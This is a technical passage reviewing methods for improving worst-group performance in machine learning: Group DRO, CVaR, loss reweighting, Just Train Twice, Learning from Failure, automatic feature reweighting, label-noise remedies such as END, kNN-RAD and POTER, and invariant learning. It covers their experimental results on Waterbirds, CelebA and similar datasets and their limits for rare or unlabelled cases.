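For wide networks, the theorem requires every example's weight to settle at a value above zero. Group DRO's weights did so in the six-image demonstration. CVaR does not normally meet this condition, because it gives zero weight to every example whose loss is below its cutoff, and the examples above the cutoff can keep changing. The linear result for squared loss still applies to CVaR if the training error goes to zero. For deep networks trained with CVaR, we have only the simpler argument that zero loss leaves nothing to correct.

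Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results about very wide networks may not transfer to ordinary ones, which learn new features as they train. Their theorem also assumes that training continues until the model fits the data. This assumption doesn't hold if developers stop training early, add strong regularisation (a penalty or other restriction that keeps the model from fitting the data perfectly), or use so much data that the model never fits it all.

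In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why stopping early helps. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at about step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70.

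In one simplified mathematical model, when common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, average-loss training takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes from each other as it takes to tell the common classes from each other. Reweighting removes most of this delay, but both methods eventually reach the same final state, so the difference between them remains only if training stops early. The analysis uses squared loss, and its weights are based on known classes, so it does not show that a method could find the right weights for a hidden group.

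Regularisation makes little difference unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularised wide network trained with squared loss still gets its training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinary average-loss network by at most roughly a constant times √ε. In the six-image demonstration, all three methods ended at the same point with a weak penalty. With a penalty 100 times stronger, they ended at different points, but none of them fitted the training data.

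When developers pretrain a large language model on huge amounts of text, they may use most of it only about once, and the loss never gets close to zero. The weights given to examples in the loss can then have a lasting effect. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compared models trained on 30 billion tokens (word fragments) of general knowledge and mathematics that differed only in how much each kind of text counted in the loss. A rule that adjusted the weights during training scored 12.13 points higher than equal weights on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and 0.84 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the rule requires a label for the kind of text each token comes from, and it gives more weight to the kind with the lower loss, which is the opposite of DRO. The experiment therefore shows that weights matter in this setting, but not that choosing them for the worst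 case would help.

*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) also qualifies the negative result. It proves that well-chosen weights can tighten the upper limit on a model's error by a constant factor in selected regions of the data where the right answer is relatively clear. A dangerous rare group may be outside those regions, though, and a tighter limit does not prove that the error itself is lower.

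### Group DRO with strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues' solution was to combine Group DRO with much stronger regularisation. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each labelled group, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(step size × loss).
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
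4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the example's loss, with a step proportional to its group's weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight gradually. If one group's loss is 1 higher than another's and the step size for the weights is 0.01, the first group's weight relative to the second's grows by about 1% each time the algorithm has updated both groups. After 100 rounds, it is about 2.7 times as large. Earlier methods switched to whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found less stable.

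To keep the network from fitting every example, they used either a penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual strength, or a small fixed number of passes through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Regularisation | Average-loss training, training images | Average-loss training, new images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
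| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. When a network cannot fit every example, training on average loss puts the errors in the smallest group, where they raise the average least. Group DRO shifts those errors to other groups. On MultiNLI, early stopping with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, but a stronger regularisation penalty did not help.

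Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and the developer chooses the constant C. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

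These large gains come from experiments, not from a theorem. Sagawa and colleagues' proof that their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, which is not true of neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives a guarantee for a non-convex model, but only for a single neuron. Group DRO can also lower performance in practice. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues trained four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard Group DRO lowered the three smaller models' scores on the main categories by an average of 1.9 points, while a version that gave extra weight only to groups whose losses stayed high improved all four models.

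For unforeseen cases, the biggest limitation of Group DRO is that it needs a group label on every training example. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population with at least two groups contains at least one whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either average-loss training already does as well as possible on the worst of the remaining groups, or some optimal Group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than average-loss training would. Protecting the listed groups can therefore worsen performance on an unlisted one, though the result does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

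Group-agnostic DRO can also use a strong penalty or early stopping, and neither technique in itself requires group labels. But we cannot tell from Sagawa and colleagues' results whether an adversary without labels would put its weight on the right examples once the network can no longer fit every example.

### Losses that keep the weights effective

Another remedy changes the loss function. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attributed the weights' fading effect to logistic loss, which falls exponentially at large margins. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. With that loss, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which still matters however large the margins become. For linear classifiers, they proved that the final boundary depends on the weights even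 when the model fits every training example.

They also proved that this can improve accuracy on new data. The proof assumes that two classes form separate clusters, that the training data contains τ times as many examples of the common class as of the rare one, and that the test data contains equal numbers of both. With the new loss and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, the error can go to zero as the data grows. The widest-gap boundary that logistic loss produces has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough. The usual weight is τ, so for a tenfold imbalance the rare class would get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

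Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks past the point of 100% training accuracy on cats and dogs and on a small sample of CelebA whose rarest group had 33 images. The new loss beat reweighted logistic loss by up to nine percentage points. They chose the weights using known classes or groups, so the method was not group-agnostic. Zhai and colleagues point out that the linear theory also works for weights that change during training and settle above zero, which need not come from group labels. But a loss that makes weights more effective also increases the effect of badly chosen weights, including those on mislabelled examples.

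### Retraining only the last layer

A typical classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, which a final linear layer combines into a decision. Last-layer retraining changes only that last layer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, describe the hypothesis behind the method, which is that a network that relies on the background has still learned useful features of the bird, but its last layer gives the background too much weight.

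The original version, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on average loss.
2. Take labelled data that the network has not trained on, and keep the same number of examples from each group.
3. Compute the network's features for these examples without changing the network.
4. Fit a new final layer to those features, with a penalty on large parameters.

The network has not fitted the held-out examples, so they can reveal mistakes that don't show up on the training data. The final layer also has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit all the held-out examples, and the example weights still affect what it learns.

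Deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for the held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the classes was sometimes enough, without any group labels. They called this a "free lunch" because retraining the last layer on a held-out part of the training data could improve worst-group accuracy, even though that part was as unbalanced as the rest.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues later revised that conclusion in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They varied the balance of the groups in the training and held-out data separately, and found that retraining brought a significant gain only when the held-out data was better balanced. Part of the earlier gain on Waterbirds came from using its validation set, which had been balanced so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. A developer who does not know the groups cannot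 balance the data this way.

Automatic feature reweighting is meant to create the balance without group labels. It weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct label and γ is a constant, and also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. If the network does badly on a hidden group, that group gains weight even if nobody has named it. According to Gourabathina and colleagues, though, developers still rely on group labels to choose the method's settings.

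Theory also limits how rare a group can be. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a simplified version of last-layer retraining with two known classes, normally distributed features and squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the held-out data, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

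r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the formula gives a weight of 7, while the usual choice would be 4. The formula works only if δ is less than 2π, so there must be more than half as many rare examples as features. Otherwise, no weight makes the error rates equal, and the rare class always does worse. With five rare examples, ten features would be too many. Real features often overlap, so their effective number can be lower, but there may still be no weight that equalizes the error rates for a group with only a handful of examples.

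Gourabathina and colleagues reduce the number of parameters further. Their method gives more weight to held-out examples where the network assigned a low probability to the correct label, and finds the few directions in which the features of these examples vary most. It then learns a small correction to the network's output along only those directions. The method can run without group labels, even for choosing its settings. Run this way, it raised worst-group accuracy on intensive-care records by 6.1 points over average-loss training. But the correction depends on the held-out data, so it cannot target a failure that never appears there.

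## Do a model's errors reveal the cases that matter?

Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong, and other group-agnostic methods do much the same. These methods assume that the original network learns a shortcut and errs mainly on the rare group, where the shortcut fails, so its errors should help identify that group. This works less well when more of the errors have other causes.

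### Just Train Twice

The error upweighting method that Liu and colleagues introduced is called Just Train Twice. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on average loss, but stop early.
2. Collect every training example that the model misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again on average loss.

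With λ = 1, the method is ordinary average-loss training. Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which a model can use mentions of a demographic group as a shortcut for spotting toxic comments. The method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, which closed about 75% of the gap between average-loss training and Group DRO.

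They then used the group labels to check what the error sets contained. The size of each error set follows from their other figures.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Worst group's share of the error set | Share of the worst group in the error set | Approximate size of the error set | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 5% of the data | 14 points |
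| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 9% | 34 points |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 11% | 12 points |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 30% | 5 points |

The error sets contained most of the worst group, but that group never made up more than a fifth of any error set. On MultiNLI, the first model made so many other errors that the group's share only doubled.

On Waterbirds, more than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model missed them because waterbirds are the less common class. These images were still useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. But replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The error set therefore seems to help by showing roughly which groups need more weight, and the particular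 images from those groups matter little.

CVaR training also gives extra weight to examples with high losses, but it reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, it sometimes gave extra weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while Just Train Twice consistently included nearly 90%. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the error set every 10 passes through the data, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. As the second model improves on the rare group, the group drops out of the error set and loses its extra weight.

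### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) studied when a network learns a shortcut. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in 99% of its training images. A network trained to recognise the digits was right about only 50.3% of new images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such images. But when the task was to recognise the colour, the digit did no harm, and accuracy was almost 100%. The shortcut was a problem only when it was easier to learn than the real task.

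*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification (2022)* reports the same pattern for X-rays from two sources. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, while one trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

Nam and colleagues also found that the network learned the examples that fit the shortcut first. The loss on the other examples rose, and began to fall only after the loss on the shortcut examples was close to zero. Their method uses this difference in timing to train two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one corrected.

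The biased network uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual classification loss, −ln p, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, but one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples the network already gets right, which early on are mostly those where the shortcut gives the correct label.

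The corrected network uses the usual loss, with each example weighted by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + corrected network's loss).

If the losses are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.25. Examples on which the biased network has a high loss therefore have the most influence.

When 99.5% of the coloured digits followed the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on images without it from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA photographs that go against the usual link between gender and hair colour, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. The method depends on the first network being thoroughly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with the usual loss on the dataset where 99% of digits followed the shortcut, it partly learned the digits too, and the corrected network did no better than one trained in the ordinary way.

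They acknowledge that someone has to judge whether the dataset contains a shortcut that is easier to learn than the task. This requires much less information than group labels, but for an unforeseen case, people may still not know whether such a shortcut exists.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 80% of the training data until it fitted that data, instead of making the first model deliberately weak. They used the network's predictions on the other 20% to set the weights described earlier. They then kept these weights fixed and refitted the network's last layer, with a penalty for moving far from its original values.

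This added about 6% to the training time, while Just Train Twice took about three times as long as average-loss training. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. With γ = 4.4, the four Waterbirds groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is far more even than their shares of the data.

On CelebA, no value of γ came close to balancing the groups. Blond men were the worst group, but blond women were the second worst and more than ten times as numerous, so the women received far more of the weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network also failed to balance the groups, which is strong evidence that the predictions do not contain enough information to pick out the blond men, whatever formula turns them into weights. When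 the researchers used group labels to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy reached about 86%.

### An error set with mixed causes

A model's errors can have several causes. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, including a rare group of 100, and the first model misses 60 of that group. Another 300 items are common cases with wrong labels, so the model's correct answers on all of them count as errors. It also misses 100 common cases that are correctly labeled but hard.

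| Items in the error set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | 60 | 13% |
| Common cases with wrong labels | 300 | 65% |
| Hard common cases | 100 | 22% |
| Total | 460 | 100% |

The rare group makes up 1% of the data but 13% of the errors, so the errors are informative. But if the second round of training includes each item the model got wrong 20 times, the rare group, including the 40 members the model got right, makes up only 6.6% of the new training set, while items with wrong labels make up 32%, up from 3%.

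Mislabeled items do more damage than the hard cases, because extra weight on them teaches the model wrong answers, while extra weight on a correctly labeled hard case may be wasted. The problem gets worse as the group gets rarer, because the number of wrong labels depends on the whole dataset and does not shrink with the group. If the group had 10 members and the model missed six of them, the error set would contain 406 items, and only 1.5% of them would be rare cases.

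### Wrong labels

Zhai and colleagues showed in their DORO paper how sensitive DRO is to such examples. They trained a small network on COMPAS with average-loss training and with two kinds of DRO, CVaR and chi-squared. Both kinds of DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. They then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. After this, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training became only slightly less accurate, but DRO became much less accurate and unstable again.

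Error upweighting can fail even more badly. In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reported a similar test of automatic feature reweighting. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The set-ups differed, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

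| Method | Waterbirds, original labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | CelebA, original labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |

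Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds creates about 480 wrong labels, compared with 56 images of waterbirds on land. With 20% flipped, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 13.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second model had largely learned to give the wrong answer. This may be because of the extra weight given to the error set. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the error set consists of exactly those images, the wrong labels have a total weight of 0.2λ and the correct ones 0.8, so the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones whenever λ is above 4.

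A developer with correctly labelled validation data could notice this and lower λ. But as λ approaches 1, the method becomes average-loss training and the gain disappears.

Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that a biased network has not fitted. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* notes that the loss used for the biased network was originally a remedy for wrong labels, because it makes a network fit clean examples quickly and mislabelled ones slowly. The extra weight can therefore go to mislabelled examples as well as rare cases.

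### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO as a remedy. In each batch of training examples, it discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. An example discarded in one batch can count again later, when its loss may be lower.

On CelebA, this raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR from 66.4% to 72.2%, while for chi-squared DRO the difference was within the margin of error. Accuracy also varied less during training. The researchers chose the settings for these results using labelled validation groups, because no method they tried for choosing them without labels worked well.

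The developer has to choose ε, the fraction of data to discard, without knowing how many labels are wrong. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when the researchers discarded 0.5% of the data and fell when they discarded too much. They suspect that about 0.5% of the examples are outliers. The smallest group they tested made up about 0.8% of the data, so if its members had the highest losses, discarding 0.5% would remove more than half of them.

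This is a problem for any method that trims outliers, because the rarest real cases can look exactly like outliers. In the invented example, suppose the developer somehow knows that 300 labels are wrong and discards the 300 errors with the highest losses. If the rare cases and the wrong labels have equally high losses, about 50 of the 60 rare cases are discarded too. The remaining 160 errors then include 10 rare cases, or 6%, down from the original 13%. If the wrong labels all have higher losses than the rare cases, the same rule discards only wrong labels, and the share of rare cases rises to 38%. The developer can't tell from the losses alone which situation applies.

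The theory has the same limit. Zhai and colleagues proved that if the fraction of outliers is at most ε, the loss of every group with a share of at least α is no more than the larger of

3 × the CVaR after discarding, and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss on clean data. With α = 0.8%, ε = 0.5% and σ = 1, the second quantity is about 27, so the guarantee says almost nothing about a group that small. The researchers also proved that some additional error is unavoidable for any method that sees only the contaminated data.

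### Uncertainty instead of loss

Oh and colleagues replace loss with predictive uncertainty, which depends on the model's probabilities but not on the label. They measure it by entropy. For two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 0.69, when it gives each class a probability of 50%.

Suppose an image of a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird". If a model gives "landbird" a probability of 98%, its loss on this image is high, at 3.9, but its entropy is only 0.10. If the same model gives both classes 50% for a waterbird in a forest, the loss is only 0.69, but the entropy is at its maximum. Selecting the images with the highest entropy therefore picks the waterbird and leaves out the mislabeled landbird.

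The researchers proved that, for a simplified two-class problem with a linear model, the examples the model is most uncertain about are mostly ones whose shortcut features point to the wrong class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among examples with a high loss.

The method, END, needs a first network that has not memorised the wrong labels and is not overconfident. If the network is 98% sure that the waterbird in the forest is a landbird, the image has the same loss and entropy as the mislabelled landbird, and END misses it. To prevent this, Oh and colleagues use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, penalise confident predictions, and average the predictions of several versions of the network saved during training. They then train a second network on the data with the most uncertain examples repeated.

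With 30% of the labels flipped, END's worst-group accuracy was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, only slightly lower than with the original labels. Up to 30% of the examples that END selected on Waterbirds belonged to the two small groups, which make up 5% of the data. But with the original labels, Just Train Twice did slightly better than END on Waterbirds. END also doesn't exclude hard common cases, since a model should be uncertain about a truly ambiguous case. Oh and colleagues suggest separating uncertainty due to the data from uncertainty due to the model, but leave this to future work.

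### Correcting the labels first

Another option is to repair the labels before looking for errors. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a first model that resists wrong labels is not enough. Its correct answer for a mislabelled image doesn't match the label, so the image ends up in the error set.

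Their method uses a network's learned features to find each example's k nearest neighbours, then replaces the example's label with the one most of those neighbours have. It then builds the error set and retrains the last layer. kNN-RAD is the version in which the first model is strongly regularised.

This works if the classes form separate clusters and the wrong labels are spread evenly among them. But it can also mislabel rare cases. If k is 25 and only 10 of a rare example's neighbours share its correct label, the vote changes the label to a wrong one. Stromberg and colleagues note that a small cluster with many wrong labels can stay uncorrected.

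The October 2026 study tested this weakness by flipping labels only in the groups where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the researchers flipped 60% of the labels in those two groups, about 144 of the 4,795 labels overall (3%), and kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%. When they instead flipped 10% of all labels, more than three times as many, worst-group accuracy was still 82.4%. Concentrated errors are a realistic concern because people may well mislabel unusual images more often than ordinary ones.

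### Comparing the data with a reference set

The same study introduced POTER, which does not use loss and instead compares the training data with a small reference set that has both class and group labels. For Waterbirds, the standard reference set is 599 validation images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

POTER uses optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one collection of points into another with the smallest total penalty, where moving a point further adds a larger penalty. The distance between two images depends on features from a network that was not trained on the bird task. Each image can be matched only to reference images with the same class label. The calculation gives every training image a score f, which measures how much the total penalty would rise if that image had slightly more weight. The image's training weight is then proportional to e^(−f/τ), where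 a smaller τ makes the weights less even. The researchers adjust the weights so that the classes count equally, cap the largest ones, and train a single model.

If a landbird in a forest is mislabeled "waterbird", the method compares it with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight. On average, a waterbird on land had 10.2 times the weight it would have had if all images counted equally, compared with 1.9 times for a waterbird on water and 0.3 times for a landbird on land.

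Measuring only the distance to the nearest reference images worked much less well than optimal transport, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% instead of 90.9%. With distance alone, many training images can get high weights because they are close to the same few reference images. Optimal transport limits the weight each reference image can absorb, so the training images close to it have to share that weight.

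The table compares worst-group accuracy for the three remedies. The study tested only kNN-RAD and POTER with concentrated errors, and its figures for END come from Oh and colleagues.

| Dataset and wrong labels | END | kNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none added | 82.8% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds, 30% of all labels | 81.8% | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| Waterbirds, 30% in the two small groups | not tested | 72.6% | 86.4% |
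| Waterbirds, 60% in the two small groups | not tested | 7.5% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, none added | 82.6% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, 30% of all labels | 77.8% | 70.2% | 78.2% |
| CelebA, 30% among blond men | not tested | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| CelebA, 60% among blond men | not tested | 63.7% | 84.8% |

POTER did well in both kinds of test, but the researchers used a different reference set for each. When they flipped labels everywhere, half the images in the set followed the shortcut and half did not. When they concentrated the errors, the set contained only images that did not follow the shortcut. A developer with real data may not know which kind of error to prepare for.

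POTER's advantage also disappeared on CivilComments. With 30% of all labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 63.3% for automatic feature reweighting. The researchers explain that tuning had made automatic feature reweighting's weights nearly equal within each class, so the method mainly balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. That was enough because the dataset's main imbalance is its shortage of toxic comments.

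The reference set can be small or imperfect. On Waterbirds, about 60 reference images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.8%. Accuracy was still 82.5% when about 60% of the reference images labeled "waterbird" actually showed landbirds. POTER reached 89.3% with the whole validation set as the reference and no group labels, but someone who knew the groups had already balanced that set.

POTER's main limitation for unforeseen cases is its dependence on a reference set. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble that set, and nobody can deliberately add an unlisted case to it. The study leaves groups missing from the validation data as an open problem.

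### Cases that are hard for any model

Some errors occur because the inputs do not contain enough information to predict the answer. Two people with identical records in COMPAS may later behave differently, and no model can be right about both. Models trained to minimise average loss were only about 69% accurate on this dataset. Many of the 1,000 "outliers" that Zhai and colleagues removed may therefore have been people whose behaviour was hard to predict, rather than mistakes in the data.

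Extra weight cannot supply the missing information. It can also take weight away from groups for which the model could still improve. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, address this for patients who have had different medical tests. They replace a group's loss with its excess loss, which is

the group's current loss − the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group.

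For example, suppose one group has a loss of 0.60 and could at best reach 0.58, while another has a loss of 0.40 and could reach 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, although its loss can fall by only 0.02. Ranking by excess loss would prioritize the second group, whose loss can fall by 0.30.

The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it. They train separate models for each group on part of its data, test them on the rest, and subtract a margin for statistical error. On medical datasets, their framework reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. The framework also shares information between groups, so the gain does not come entirely from using excess loss.

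This approach needs known groups with enough members to estimate what is achievable. In this application, the groups are easy to identify because a hospital knows which tests each patient had. The estimate would be very uncertain for a group with only a handful of cases, and impossible for an unlisted group. A low excess loss also does not mean that a group is safe. If a model does badly on patients who have not had a crucial test, the remedy may be to order the test.

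### Rare cases the model has memorised

An error set can also leave out rare cases because the first model has memorised them. If that model fits every training example, as networks did on Waterbirds, the error set is empty.

Just Train Twice avoids this by stopping the first model's training early. If training stops too soon, the error set includes many examples that the model hasn't learned yet, and if it goes on too long, the error set shrinks towards nothing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model made between 40 and 60 passes through the data, and lower outside that range. Liu and colleagues used validation labels to choose the number of passes, and the gains largely disappeared without those labels.

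Automatic feature reweighting avoids the problem by using held-out examples. But holding out 20% of the data may leave too few examples of very rare cases. Of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 11 would be held out. If a dangerous situation occurs only five times in the data, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that none of the five is held out. If just one is, the method has a single example to use in correcting the last layer.

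### Errors that differ in the harm they cause

All of these methods start from a loss, or from the predictions of a model trained on one, and a loss usually measures only how far the model's answer is from the label. Suppose two X-rays both show a collapsed lung, and a model gives that diagnosis a probability of 10% on each. The loss is 2.3 in both cases. If one patient already has a chest drain and the other is untreated, the error on the untreated patient is much more dangerous, but automatic feature reweighting gives both X-rays the same weight.

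Correct labels and plenty of data would not change this. In the invented example, even a perfect method for removing wrong labels and hard cases would leave 60 errors on the rare group, and it would not show whether any of them could hurt someone. A dangerous error could also be among the 100 hard cases it removed. A group that deserves priority because errors on it are harmful might not have an unusually high loss. If a model misses 3% of cases of one condition and 10% of another, these methods favour the second, even if the first is fatal and the second is trivial.

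The difference also matters when a method improves accuracy for one group at the expense of others. Qiu and colleagues tested automatic feature reweighting on detecting pneumonia in X-rays from two sources. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%, or about 25 more errors per 100 patients. If the worst group made up 1% of patients, the method would prevent about half an error in that group for every 100 patients overall. The change would be worthwhile only if an error in that group were at least about 50 times as harmful as one elsewhere. That may be true of some conditions, but we can't tell from the loss.

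A developer can multiply each example's loss by an estimate of the harm an error would cause, so that missing an untreated lung counts for more than missing a treated one. But someone has to know that treatment matters and record who has had it, and overseers lack that kind of knowledge about an unforeseen case. Training a language model on a learned reward, a score that predicts human approval, does not solve this problem, because the reward can also miss a harm that nobody thought to rate.

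## Can hidden groups or environments be inferred from the data?

A loss is a single number for each example, so it cannot show what badly handled cases have in common. The third family of methods tries to find that common property by dividing the training data into groups or environments.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning keeps the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Suppose a marking on the X-ray film is associated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, while a shadow on the lung indicates pneumonia equally well at both. The model should then use the shadow and ignore the marking.

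More formally, a model turns an input x into features Φ(x). The features are invariant if, for every value of Φ(x) and every pair of environments,

mean label given Φ(x) in environment 1 = mean label given Φ(x) in environment 2.

Features that never vary can satisfy this trivially, so training also has to reward accuracy. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), adds a penalty to the loss. For each environment, the penalty measures how quickly the loss would change if we multiplied the model's output by a number slightly different from 1. The penalty is zero when the output's scale is already the best one for every environment.

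In a standard test, a model has to tell coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, found that a model trained to minimise average loss relied on colour and scored 13.8% on the test images. IRM, which used the environment labels, scored 65.5%.

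### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

Creager and colleagues then asked whether invariant learning could work without environment labels. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually on average loss.
2. Keep this model fixed, and search for the division of the training examples into two environments that makes IRM's penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two inferred environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

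The researchers proved that if the reference model has learned only colour, the worst split puts the images whose colour matches their label in one environment and all the others in the second. Colour is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the new model learns to ignore colour. EIIL scored 68.4% on the test images, slightly more than IRM with the real environments, which differ much less because colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

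On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same environment. Training with Group DRO on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for the true groups. For the much larger CivilComments dataset, the researchers used a faster search that separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, much as Just Train Twice does.

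EIIL depends on a reference model that relies on the shortcut. To test this, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels among the coloured digits. With more than 20% wrong, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so average-loss training learned shape and did well. EIIL failed there because it treated shape as the feature to discard. It worked at every noise level when the researchers gave it a reference model that used only colour, but building such a model requires already knowing the shortcut.

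### Clustering and adversarial grouping

In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues present GEORGE, a method for finding groups in the features a network has learned. They train a network to minimize average loss and cluster each class's examples by their features. They then train a second network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

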